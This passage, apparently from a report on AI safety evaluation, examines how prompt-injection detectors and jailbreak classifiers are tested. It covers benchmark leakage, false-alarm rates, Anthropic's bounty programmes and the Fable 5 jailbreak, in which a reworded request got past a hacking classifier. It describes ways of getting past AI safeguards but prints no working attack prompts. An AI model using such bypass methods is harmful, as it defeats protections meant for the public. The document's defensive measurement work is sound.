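A developer who downloads a detector can't easily hold out datasets, because someone else has already trained it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen such detectors, small guard models that look for prompt injections in the text an agent's tools return. They include Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Liu used three benchmarks: AgentDojo, the simulated workplace; τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline; and BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

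Both agent benchmarks come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, which were harmless because nobody had planted an attack. Liu then planted an attack, ran the same calls again, and labelled each output that changed as an attack. An earlier version of the test searched the outputs for the attack's exact text and mislabelled many attacks as harmless because AgentDojo reformats long passages.

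The table shows the share of attacks caught by each detector, for seven of the detectors, with the threshold set so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that false alarms would have stopped if each detector had used its default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo tasks stopped |
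|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 97.9% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. When Liu switched to five other AgentDojo attack templates, PIGuard still caught only 7.9% of the attacks. Prismor and Sheltron roughly swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks.

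Liu measured the agreement between benchmarks with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the detectors in the same order and 0 if one order gives no information about the other. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, none of these is clearly different from zero. Rankings may therefore carry over a little from one benchmark to another, but not enough to choose a product based on one benchmark. People still do this, and Liu cites a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects planted instructions effectively.

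### What PIGuard had seen before

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it. It contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which are whole emails, tables and coding answers, some with planted attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu looked for the first 80 characters of each attack and found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from BIPIA's training half, but none from its test half.

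The 95.1% comes only from test-half attacks, so PIGuard was not repeating memorised answers. When Liu included the training half, detection rose only to 97.9%. The attacks in both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of documents, and PIGuard seems to have learned that shared form. Its developers did nothing unusual, since the split is meant for training on one half and testing on the other. But Mozilla.ai took a result about PIGuard's performance on BIPIA as evidence about planted instructions in general.

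However, some of the surrounding documents do appear in PIGuard's training data. Liu also searched that data for the first 120 characters of each of BIPIA's harmless documents and found matches for 31% of the emails and 22% of the code documents, but almost none of the tables. Training on these documents could lead PIGuard to give them lower scores. The threshold could then be lower while keeping false alarms at 1%, so PIGuard would catch more attacks. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of the shared form.

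Liu tested more directly whether PIGuard is better at catching attacks whose wording was in its training data. The attacks planted in τ-bench came from InjecAgent. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Liu put all 62 into product names, which an outside seller might write, so that attacks from the training data and the other nine appeared in the same context. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

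Familiar wording therefore gave no visible advantage in a new setting, but the comparison is small because the unseen group has only nine attacks. If Liu used all 62 attacks about equally often, the nine account for roughly 85 outputs, and the 55.8% could be off by about 11 points in either direction even if the outputs were independent. The comparison could have missed a modest advantage, but not one large enough to explain the difference between 2% and 95%.

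Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the five parts of its training data that contain attacks on agents and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions. Those parts did contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, as the agent benchmarks do. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form.

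The other detectors fit this explanation less well. According to its documentation, Sheltron also trained on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20% of AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2's documentation lists no such training, yet both versions caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms. Form clearly matters for PIGuard, but Liu could not inspect enough training data to show how much it matters in general.

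Another way to rule out leakage is to use a model older than the test. Liu used two general-purpose language models to check whether a tool's output contained instructions to do something the user had not requested. Training data for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised AgentDojo. It detected 55% of AgentDojo attacks and 78% of τ-bench attacks, while the other, Qwen2.5-7B, detected 57% and 54%. Both did worse than the best dedicated detectors. The two general-purpose models' input included the user's request, which is an advantage, but adding the request to Sheltron's input lowered its detection rate on AgentDojo from 20% to 9%.

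Test data that overlaps with the tuning data can also hide weakness to a whole type of attack. Some BIPIA attacks ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. PIGuard's result alone would not show that the other approaches miss most of these attacks.

### False alarms on tool outputs

Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any harmless output during it, so a moderate false-positive rate could stop most tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have stopped 60% of the tasks. JasperLS flagged 78.5%, which would have stopped 98%. Many of the flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

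At its default threshold in Liu's test, PIGuard caught 73% of AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same set. Its detection rate fell to 2.1% only when Liu raised the threshold to cut false alarms to 1%. The results at the default threshold help to explain why, in the tests of Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard blocked nearly all the fixed attacks but made one agent fail many ordinary tasks.

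Detectors' false-positive rates on ordinary text did not predict their rates on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2, another of the detectors, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. False-positive rates on the two agent benchmarks were correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.67. A developer can therefore get some idea of a detector's false-positive rate by running it on harmless outputs from a similar agent.

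The layout of the text accounts for some of the false alarms. AgentDojo's outputs label each piece of data with a field name, and removing these names lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20% to 6.7% without reducing the share of attacks it caught. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and its false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 86% to 4% when Liu marked the outputs as tool results. Neither change fixed the detection problem. With the field names removed and false alarms held at 1%, PIGuard caught only 3% of AgentDojo attacks.

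### How far Liu's results reach

Both agent benchmarks use simulated tools, and real web pages and long documents are messier. Since layout alone changed the false-positive rates so much, the exact figures would differ in a real product. Liu also chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and putting them in customer reviews instead of product names might have favoured other detectors. All the attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker would lower the detection rates further.

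Liu could audit training data only for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, and the searches covered only exact copies. Horizon-Labs may have trained on paraphrases of AgentDojo's attacks, which neither search would have found. The study did not include commercial detectors, whose customers usually can't see the training data.

Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts that the test used, one of the routes of leakage described above. Liu acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a product's developer has to choose the threshold beforehand. It also makes some results unstable. AgentDojo's test had 585 harmless outputs, so the six with the highest scores largely determined the threshold. As a result, the Llama model's detection rate of 55% has a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. PIGuard's rate of 2.1% is more precise, with an interval from 0% to 4.4%.

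### The guard model's other 300 attacks

The developers of the example defence check their guard model's tuning data against the benchmark. They find no copies when they search for shared 13-word runs, but when they compare the wrappers by hand, they find that 14 of the benchmark's 20 attack strategies use templates that also appear in the tuning data. Each strategy is applied to 50 tasks, so those 14 account for 700 of the 1,000 attacks.

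| Attacks | Number | Caught by the guard model | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates also in the tuning data | 700 | 686 | 14 | 2% |
| Other templates | 300 | 214 | 86 | 29% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The guard model misses 29% of the attacks with unfamiliar templates, almost three times the published rate. The 10% depends on the mix of attacks in the benchmark:

overall miss rate = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 28.7% = 10%.

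The same guard model would have missed 2% of attacks if every template had been familiar, and 29% if none had been. The developers should publish the two rates separately. The 29% rate is the better guide to how the guard model would handle a new kind of attack, but it is rough. The 95% interval for 86 misses in 300 attacks is about 24% to 34%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the attacks use only six strategies.

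The six unfamiliar strategies might also be harder to catch. To find out, the developers can remove the 14 shared templates from the tuning data, retrain the guard model, and set its threshold without looking at the benchmark. If the retrained model still catches about 98% of the 700 attacks, those attacks were easy to catch. If it catches closer to 71%, the original catch rate depended on having the templates in the tuning data.

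The researchers should also check whether the 2 attacks that got past the complete defence used unfamiliar templates. If both did, the success rate for such attacks was 2 in 300, or 0.67%, more than three times the published 0.2%.

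## Estimating errors on real traffic

The example defence stops 99.8% of the attacks in its benchmark and blocks 1% of the harmless prompts. Even if both rates hold exactly after release, most of the requests it blocks will be harmless, because attacks are a tiny part of what a public chatbot receives.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose that the product receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, the share of all incoming requests that are attacks, is then 0.01%. The defence stops all but 0.2 of the attacks on an average day. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000. In general,

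share of blocks that are attacks = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks blocked per day | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99.8 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 99.8 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99.8 | 50% |

Better detection would hardly change the last column, because the defence already stops nearly every attack. Attacks make up half of the blocks only when the false-positive rate is about as low as the base rate of attacks. With 1,000 attacks a day instead of 100, the share in the first row would rise to 9%.

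Whether a share of 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. A user who has to rephrase a question loses a minute. But if the developers closed accounts after a single block, nearly all the closures would be mistakes.

False alarms do more damage to AI agents, because the layers may screen every email, web page and tool output that an agent reads. If a task involves 20 screened inputs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the defence stops the task with probability

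1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, this falls to 1%. Liu's tests showed that detectors tend to flag the same kinds of tool output repeatedly, so real errors are not independent. As a result, fewer tasks would stop overall, but some kinds would fail almost every time.

### How real conversations differ from test prompts

These calculations assume that the error rates measured on the benchmark will be the same in the product. They may differ because of distribution shift, which means that the inputs a defence receives in use differ in kind from those it was tested on.

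One difference is that real inputs can be much longer than benchmark prompts, many of which are a single sentence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot Claude.ai and found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens, or very roughly 14,000 words, though a few very long documents may account for much of that average. A classifier that blocks as soon as any passage scores too high has more chances to wrongly block a long conversation, and an attacker has more room to hide a request in one.

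Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind were building probes to detect requests for help with hacking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they found that existing activation probes had difficulty when inputs went from short to long. New probe designs solved this problem, but the probes also needed more varied training data to cope with other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

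False alarm rates also vary by subject. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained to block help with chemical weapons caused a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did. A chemistry teacher may therefore face many more refusals than the average user. Users also write in many languages and paste in code, tables and half-finished drafts, and a benchmark of short English questions can't measure how often a layer flags such inputs.

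Some false alarms have no obvious cause. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares two configurations of a defence for agents that reach their tools through a common standard. The stricter configuration caught 93% of the largest category of attacks and raised 178 false alarms, while the other caught 53% and raised 92. A random sample of eight of the 143 false alarms raised only by the stricter configuration included four ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. Raising the threshold to avoid such false alarms would have let through a comparable number of attacks with similar scores.

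Public chat logs are closer to real traffic than benchmarks are, but refusal rates measured on them can still differ from those in production. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The first rate is almost twice the second, although part of the difference may come from different traffic.

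### The same detectors on four test sets

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how much a detector's performance depends on the kind of prompts it meets, which they call the regime. They trained several small detectors on the same 694 prompts, 504 of them attacks, from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a collection of prompt injections. They used another 149 prompts from these sources to choose versions and thresholds, and then tested the detectors on four sets:

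- **Familiar sources:** 109 attacks and 40 harmless prompts from the same collections as the training data.
- **Harmful requests:** 384 requests from HarmBench and 384 everyday instructions from a collection called Alpaca.
- **Trigger words:** 339 prompt injections and 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore".
- **Standard injections:** 3,986 prompts from the Qualifire benchmark, half of them attacks.

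The simplest detector used only the frequency of words and two-word phrases. Another used an embedding model, and two more were small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which the researchers trained for the task. A combined detector added hand-written rules to RoBERTa to detect signs such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers also tested LLM Guard, an existing product, without retraining it. They repeated the experiment three times with different random divisions of the training sources.

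The table shows the average share of attacks caught when each detector flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in the test set.

| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Trigger words | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Embedding model | 71% | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 96% | 59% | 44% | 31% |
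| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| LLM Guard | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

LLM Guard was the worst of these detectors on three sets and the best on the fourth. The word-frequency detector did poorly on harmful requests but came second on trigger words, apparently because the attacks in that set have distinctive wording. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa caught 74% of the attacks from familiar sources but only 10% of the standard injections.

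The best choice of detector also depended on the metric. On the trigger-word set, the word-frequency detector had the best balance of missed attacks and false positives at the threshold chosen in advance. But with false positives limited to 1%, it caught 23% of the attacks and DeBERTa caught 35%. DeBERTa's results on this set also varied widely between the three repeats, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points at the 5% false positive rate, so a developer could not judge it reliably from a single training run.

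Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the cause is poor calibration: a detector's scores don't match the real probability of an attack. They suggest rescaling the scores, which might help a developer use the same threshold on different kinds of traffic. But their rescaling keeps all the prompts in the same order, so it can't raise the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The detectors scored some harmless prompts higher than most of the attacks, and fixing that requires a better detector.

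The study shows that rankings can change between test sets, but it doesn't show exactly why, because the attacks and the harmless prompts changed together. The training set was also small, and 5% of the 40 harmless prompts from familiar sources is only two prompts. None of the four sets is real traffic, and at least half the prompts in each are attacks.

### Four exercises and at least three systems

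Only a company with a popular product can test its defence on real traffic at scale. Anthropic has done this with its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that it trains on synthetic examples. A language model writes the examples from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic's best-known figures come from different versions of the system.

| Exercise | System | Result against attacks | Result on real traffic |
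|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty programme, over 3,000 hours | Prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | No universal jailbreak | Refused about 44% |
| 10,000 synthetic attacks | Chemical-weapons classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Public challenge, February 2025, about 3,700 hours | Demo on chemical weapons, guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four participants passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak | Not reported |
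| 2026 red-teaming, about 1,736 hours | Constitutional Classifiers++, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | Flagged 0.05% |

#### Synthetic attacks

The fall from 86% to 4.4% comes from attacks that software generated for ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so a high success rate against Claude without classifiers was to be expected. The starting rate was much lower, about 14%, when they replayed a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme against a model with ordinary safety training. The prototype's classifiers cut this to 0.5%. The researchers think the starting rate was low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards.

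An output classifier can also stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues checked what a user would have seen before each block and found harmful content in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

#### The first bounty programme

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them were active. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

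This is strong evidence, but about a system that few customers would have tolerated, because the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. At that rate, the example defence would refuse 440,000 of its million daily requests. Sharma and colleagues later used an improved method to train another version, which had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. It also did better against the old bounty prompts, but nobody had designed those prompts to attack it. The 0.38-point increase comes from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons.

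#### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak an Anthropic demo into answering eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic's announcement reports that 339 participants passed at least one level and had more than 300,000 chats between them. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

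The challenge made some things easier for attackers than real use would. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining an attack on the same system.

In a 2026 summary, Anthropic said that "a bug bounty program" had found one universal jailbreak. That jailbreak came from the public challenge, which also paid prizes, not from the earlier programme with 183 active participants.

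### What the 0.38% measured

Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 system on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of them with the classifiers than without, a difference of 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues describe 0.38% as the system's refusal rate on production traffic, but the original paper reports it as an absolute increase in refusals. The total refusal rate also included requests that Claude refused without help from the classifiers.

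In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the classifiers caused no extra refusals. The paper's error bars treat each refusal rate separately, although both systems appear to have received the same 5,000 conversations. Comparing the results conversation by conversation would have been a more sensitive test, because the classifiers can add refusals but not remove them. If the 19 extra refusals were all answers blocked by the classifiers, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

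### The 2026 version

The system in Constitutional Classifiers++ has two stages. The first is an activation probe, and the second combines the probe's score with a text classifier's. The researchers first measured the system in a shadow deployment, where a layer runs on live traffic and its decisions are recorded but nothing is blocked. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked that traffic instead of passing it on, it would have refused about 110 times as many queries as the full system flagged.

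Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries and doesn't mention any check of which were harmless. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. In the example product's traffic, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 500 flags a day. If those included all 100 attacks, only 400 would be false alarms, and the false-positive rate would be 0.04%.

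Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. But the 0.05% is the share of queries flagged, while the original system's figure is an increase in the share of conversations refused. A conversation can contain many queries, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement. It could also understate it, because Claude would have refused some of the flagged queries anyway. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's refusal rate is about 32% lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run.

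In the 2026 red-teaming, participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four systems in the paper. The rebuilt older system had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand.

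One vulnerability is too few to show that the new system is more robust. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the two exercises. The result is compatible with either a large or a small improvement.

### Why missed attacks are hard to count

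The developers of the example defence can estimate its false-positive rate by reading a sample of what it blocks. Suppose they read 500 of a day's 10,099 blocked requests and judge 495, or 99%, to be harmless. About 10,000 of the day's blocks were then false alarms, and dividing by the day's million requests gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. They don't need to know how many attacks got through, because nearly all the traffic is harmless either way.

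Estimating the detection rate requires knowing how many attacks there were, including those that nobody noticed. No one labels the requests that pass, and a successful attacker has no reason to report the defence's mistake. The number of blocks doesn't help either. If the defence caught only 50% of real attacks instead of 99.8%, blocks would fall from about 10,099 a day to 10,049, but random variation alone could easily move the daily total by 100.

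The developers could estimate how many attacks were missed by reading a random sample of the requests that passed, but at this base rate the sample would have to be very large. If they read 10,000 and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the passed requests are attacks. That still allows for nearly 300 missed attacks a day, when there were only 100 attacks in total. To show that the defence misses no more than 10 a day, they would have to read about 300,000 requests without finding one.

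Counting missed attacks in real traffic would also require almost perfect reviewers. A sample of 10,000 passed requests would contain about one missed attack at most, and reviewers who mislabelled one request in 1,000 would add 10 false attacks. Human labels are not that reliable in difficult cases. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, reviewers looked again at 84 answers on which a person and an automated grader had disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, they reversed the person's label 18 times.

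### Partial remedies

#### Running a layer without letting it block

In a shadow deployment, a layer flags requests in real traffic without blocking them, so developers can measure how often it does so before it inconveniences anyone. The model still answers the flagged requests, so reviewers can judge the whole exchange. But because no one is blocked, a shadow deployment doesn't show how harmless users would rephrase their questions or how attackers would adapt.

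A new layer in shadow mode can also reveal attacks that the existing layers miss. Suppose that reviewers confirm 80 attacks among the existing layers' flags and 60 among the new layer's, with 48 attacks in both groups. The existing layers caught 48 of the new layer's 60, or 80%. If the old and new layers miss attacks independently, the existing layers caught about 80% of all attacks, so the total is about 100. Reviewers have confirmed 92 different attacks, so about 8 escaped both.

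Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. For a layered defence, it will probably underestimate the number of attacks, because layers often miss the same ones. An attack disguised well enough to pass both layers appears in neither count.

#### Choosing which requests to review

Reviewers can find more missed attacks per hour if they concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold, or if a stronger classifier searches the logs first. Developers can correct for this uneven sampling as long as every request has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If they never sample low-scoring requests, they learn nothing about attacks that look harmless to the classifier, which are the ones most likely to get through.

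#### Inserting known attacks

Developers can send attacks through the live product from their own test accounts and count how many succeed. Because they know each one is an attack, they can measure the detection rate directly. This also tests the software around the layers, which laboratory tests may leave out. During the first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

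The rate applies only to the attacks that the developers insert, so it has the same limits as any other static test.

#### Paying for successful attacks

Bounties bring in attacks that the developers didn't think of. They measure how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, not how many attacks get through each day, and the result depends on who takes part. In the bounty for one of the intermediate 2026 designs, no participant found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone with a valuable jailbreak may also prefer to keep it secret rather than report it.

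Bounty results can also make a defence look worse than it is. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in their first programme mostly exploited the grading. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that scored points by including many technical details.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's papers give enough detail to show which figures belong together, but outsiders have to trust the figures themselves. The 2026 paper doesn't state how many queries the 0.05% is based on or break it down by language or subject. It attributes the figure to a month of shadow deployment, but an appendix caption describes the rates for all four systems as refusals in the first week after deployment. It is unclear whether the two descriptions refer to the same measurement.

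The estimates of effort also depend on private records. Anthropic estimated the red-teaming hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours for the first bounty programme. In 2026 the researchers counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes, so the vulnerability rate depends on that cut-off. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but don't give separate results for each.

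Outsiders can measure some false refusals by sending harmless questions to the product, including questions in other languages or about chemistry. They can't reproduce the mix of requests a company receives, and privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations. But a company could publish the number of queries it examined, the number it flagged, and how many of a random sample of flagged queries its reviewers judged to be attacks.

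## Watching, patching and retesting after release

The developers of the example defence have now tested it against adaptive attackers, on unfamiliar templates and on real traffic. Each result describes the product at the time of the test. The model, the layers, the users and the attacks in circulation can all change within a few months, and any of these changes can make a published figure wrong.

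A new version of the protected model may refuse different requests, and the existing defence layers may not suit it. Activation probes depend especially closely on their model, as Fomin found.

Developers also change the layers, sometimes soon after release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that, without notifying users, gave them worse answers about building advanced AI systems. After complaints, it announced that users would see when this safeguard acted, according to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic later also changed its classifiers for hacking and biology. Tests of the launch version therefore don't measure the current defences.

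A change in users can raise the false-positive rate even if the developer changes nothing. For example, a chatbot will receive more questions about toxins and viruses if hospitals start using it. Attackers also learn from each other. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A technique that took an expert weeks to find may take little skill to copy once it is public.

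### From a report to a retest

Developers can't rely on spotting a new jailbreak in their own traffic, because missed attacks are hard to count. They may first hear of one from an outside researcher, a customer or a post on social media. They then have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, and repair and retest the defence.

To reproduce a jailbreak, developers run it many times on the exact version of the product used by the person who reported it, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They should also run it with each layer switched off, to see which ones failed, and on older models, to see whether the answers offer an attacker anything new. The severity scales described earlier help them decide how urgent the repair is.

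While the developers of the example defence retrain its guard model, they could apply a quick but crude fix, such as lowering its threshold or sending every request on the affected subject to a weaker model. If they have kept their logs, they can also run the retrained guard model over past conversations to look for people who have already used the technique. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study and counter jailbreaks. It acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy harms its relationship with customers.

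If a researcher reports a jailbreak of the example defence and the developers retrain the guard model on examples of that jailbreak, the retest needs to include the reported technique, new variants of it, older attacks and harmless requests.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reported technique, 500 attempts | 310 succeed (62%) | 3 succeed (0.6%) |
| New variants, 200 attempts | 110 succeed (55%) | 58 succeed (29%) |
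| Original benchmark, 1,000 attacks | 2 succeed (0.2%) | 14 succeed (1.4%) |
| Harmless requests, 10,000 | 100 blocked (1%) | 140 blocked (1.4%) |

The repair blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who varies the technique still succeeds 29% of the time. Retraining has also made the guard model worse at catching some older attacks. At a million requests a day, the defence now blocks an additional 4,000 or so harmless requests daily.

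The people who write the variants should not see the examples used for retraining, or they may produce similar ones. If the developers then train on those variants too, the next retest will need new ones. The old attacks then remain useful only for checking that a repair has not reopened an earlier vulnerability.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations, and offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the product displays a notice to the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public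 use* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims at launch that this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found that a reworded request could get the model to do work that Anthropic had meant the classifier to block. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model.

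Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

Amazon's finding did not contradict Anthropic's launch claim, which was only about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely. The 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak did not show that the classifiers would stop every attack, and one got past them within three days.

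### Disagreement about the bypass

The US government feared that hostile states would use Anthropic's models. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, mentioned military intelligence users in China and Russia. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an official told Axios the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, even a small weakness in Fable 5's safeguards matters because the model behind them is so capable.

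Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also criticised the company for brushing the concerns aside.

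The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. with the 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

Anthropic maintained that the bypass exposed no special capability. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

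Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has helped write international standards for reporting software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the report did not show a bypass, because the researchers had asked for help that people defending software need every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". But Moussouris notes that the colleagues who agreed with her had not yet read the report.

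Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the researchers obtained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence of what others could do with the technique. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If other models could find all of these flaws, the exercise was too easy to show what only Fable 5 can do. To find that out, someone would have to try the same rewording on much harder code, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe such a test.

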